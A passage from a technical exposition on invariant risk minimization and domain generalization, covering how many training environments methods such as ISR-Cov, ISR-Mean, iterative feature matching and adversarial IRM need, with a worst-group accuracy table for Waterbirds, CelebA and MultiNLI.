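k·m/(E·Δ²),

where k and m are the numbers of invariant and shortcut dimensions, E is the number of environments, and Δ measures how far the shortcut features move between environments. Halving Δ therefore has the same effect as dividing the number of environments by four. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) adds that too little variation between environments can leave an invariance penalty with several local minima, so that training may settle on features that are not invariant.

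Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring this variation before blaming an algorithm. Their diagnostic computes the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then takes the median of those ranges. This may work if most features are shortcuts, as they generally assume in their theory, but it could easily miss a single strong shortcut such as colour.

### Linear models with few environments

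For linear models, IRM needs more environments than there are shortcut features, but not every method does. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) prove in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that two environments can be enough for any number of shortcuts under the Gaussian data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Their method ISR-Cov computes the covariance matrix of the positive examples in each environment and subtracts one matrix from the other. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices, so they cancel. What remains is

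(σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the shortcut features in the two environments and B describes how these features enter the inputs. Directions in which the difference is zero contain no shortcut, and ordinary logistic regression on those directions gives the optimal invariant predictor. The whole procedure is one matrix decomposition followed by a convex problem. It requires σ₁ and σ₂ to differ.

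ISR-Mean, a companion method, compares the means of the positive examples instead. It doesn't need the variances to differ, but it requires one more environment than there are shortcut features. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* later reduced this number for tasks with more than two classes. With 1,000 shortcut features and ten classes, about 101 environments are enough.

ISR-Cov also solves the earlier two-environment example in which IRM accepts the sum of an invariant feature and a shortcut. The shortcut's variance is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, while the invariant feature's variance doesn't change, so ISR-Cov drops the shortcut.

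In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allow the covariances of the shortcut features to take almost any form, as long as they include a random component in each environment. Each round of their algorithm uses a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions in which the features, given the label, have the same covariance across the group. A shortcut that matches in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the shortcut dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts. Chen and colleagues also prove that ERM and IRM can still fail in this model when there are no more environments than shortcuts.

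Both papers assume linear scrambling and a known number of invariant features, and their theorems assume unlimited data. Unlike IRM, they also assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The three-variable example violates this last assumption. Given Y, the cause X1 has variance 5 in one environment and 10 in the other, while the shortcut X2 has the same distribution in both. A method that selects features with a stable distribution given the label would keep the shortcut and discard the cause.

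Wang and colleagues also applied their methods to the last-layer features of networks trained with ERM. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut. In MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task, the shortcut is the presence of negation words.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with ISR-Mean | ERM with ISR-Cov | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
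| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

The gains over ERM are large, but each environment here contains the examples that share one value of the shortcut, such as a water background. The methods therefore need shortcut labels, and GroupDRO does better when it has those labels. The new methods can work with fewer labels. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% with environment labels for 10% of the Waterbirds training images.

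### Guarantees for non-linear models

Gu and colleagues, whose 2024 proof covers neural networks, replace IRMv1's scalar test with an adversary. One network predicts the label from a subset of the inputs. In each environment, another network learns to predict the first one's errors from the same subset. At its maximum, the penalty is half the average squared gap between the prediction and the true average label given those inputs. This tests the full IRM condition instead of only the scale of the output, so the mixed predictor in the two-bit example fails.

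The guarantee requires that any subset of inputs that would bias an ordinary regression gives different predictions in at least two environments. The penalty weight must also be at least eight times a threshold, which is the largest ratio of that bias to the variation between environments. For the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the threshold is about 31, so any weight above about 250 is large enough. In general, calculating the threshold requires knowing the right predictor. But with enough data, the error shrinks at the same rate whatever the weight, so one can choose a large value. With less data, the error bound can grow in proportion to the weight.

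Unlike IRMv1, the adversarial method needs a list of variables supplied in advance. Its guarantee holds only for the global optimum. The 2025 hardness paper, which shares three authors with this one, acknowledges that the gradient method used in practice performs well but has no such guarantee.

Newer results also take the variables as given, but they relax some of the other requirements and add new ones. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* covers kernel methods, which fit non-linear functions by comparing examples. The amount of data required depends mainly on how hard the relation is to estimate and grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that an invariant set is identifiable if leaving out an invariant input breaks the invariance, adding a shortcut also breaks it, and shortcuts don't exactly compensate for missing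 invariant inputs.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments can identify a very general class of causal models if every noise term changes between environments. Colored MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because its label noise is always 25%. The paper also shows that the condition is partly testable, unlike many assumptions in this field, because violations can be detected from the observed data.
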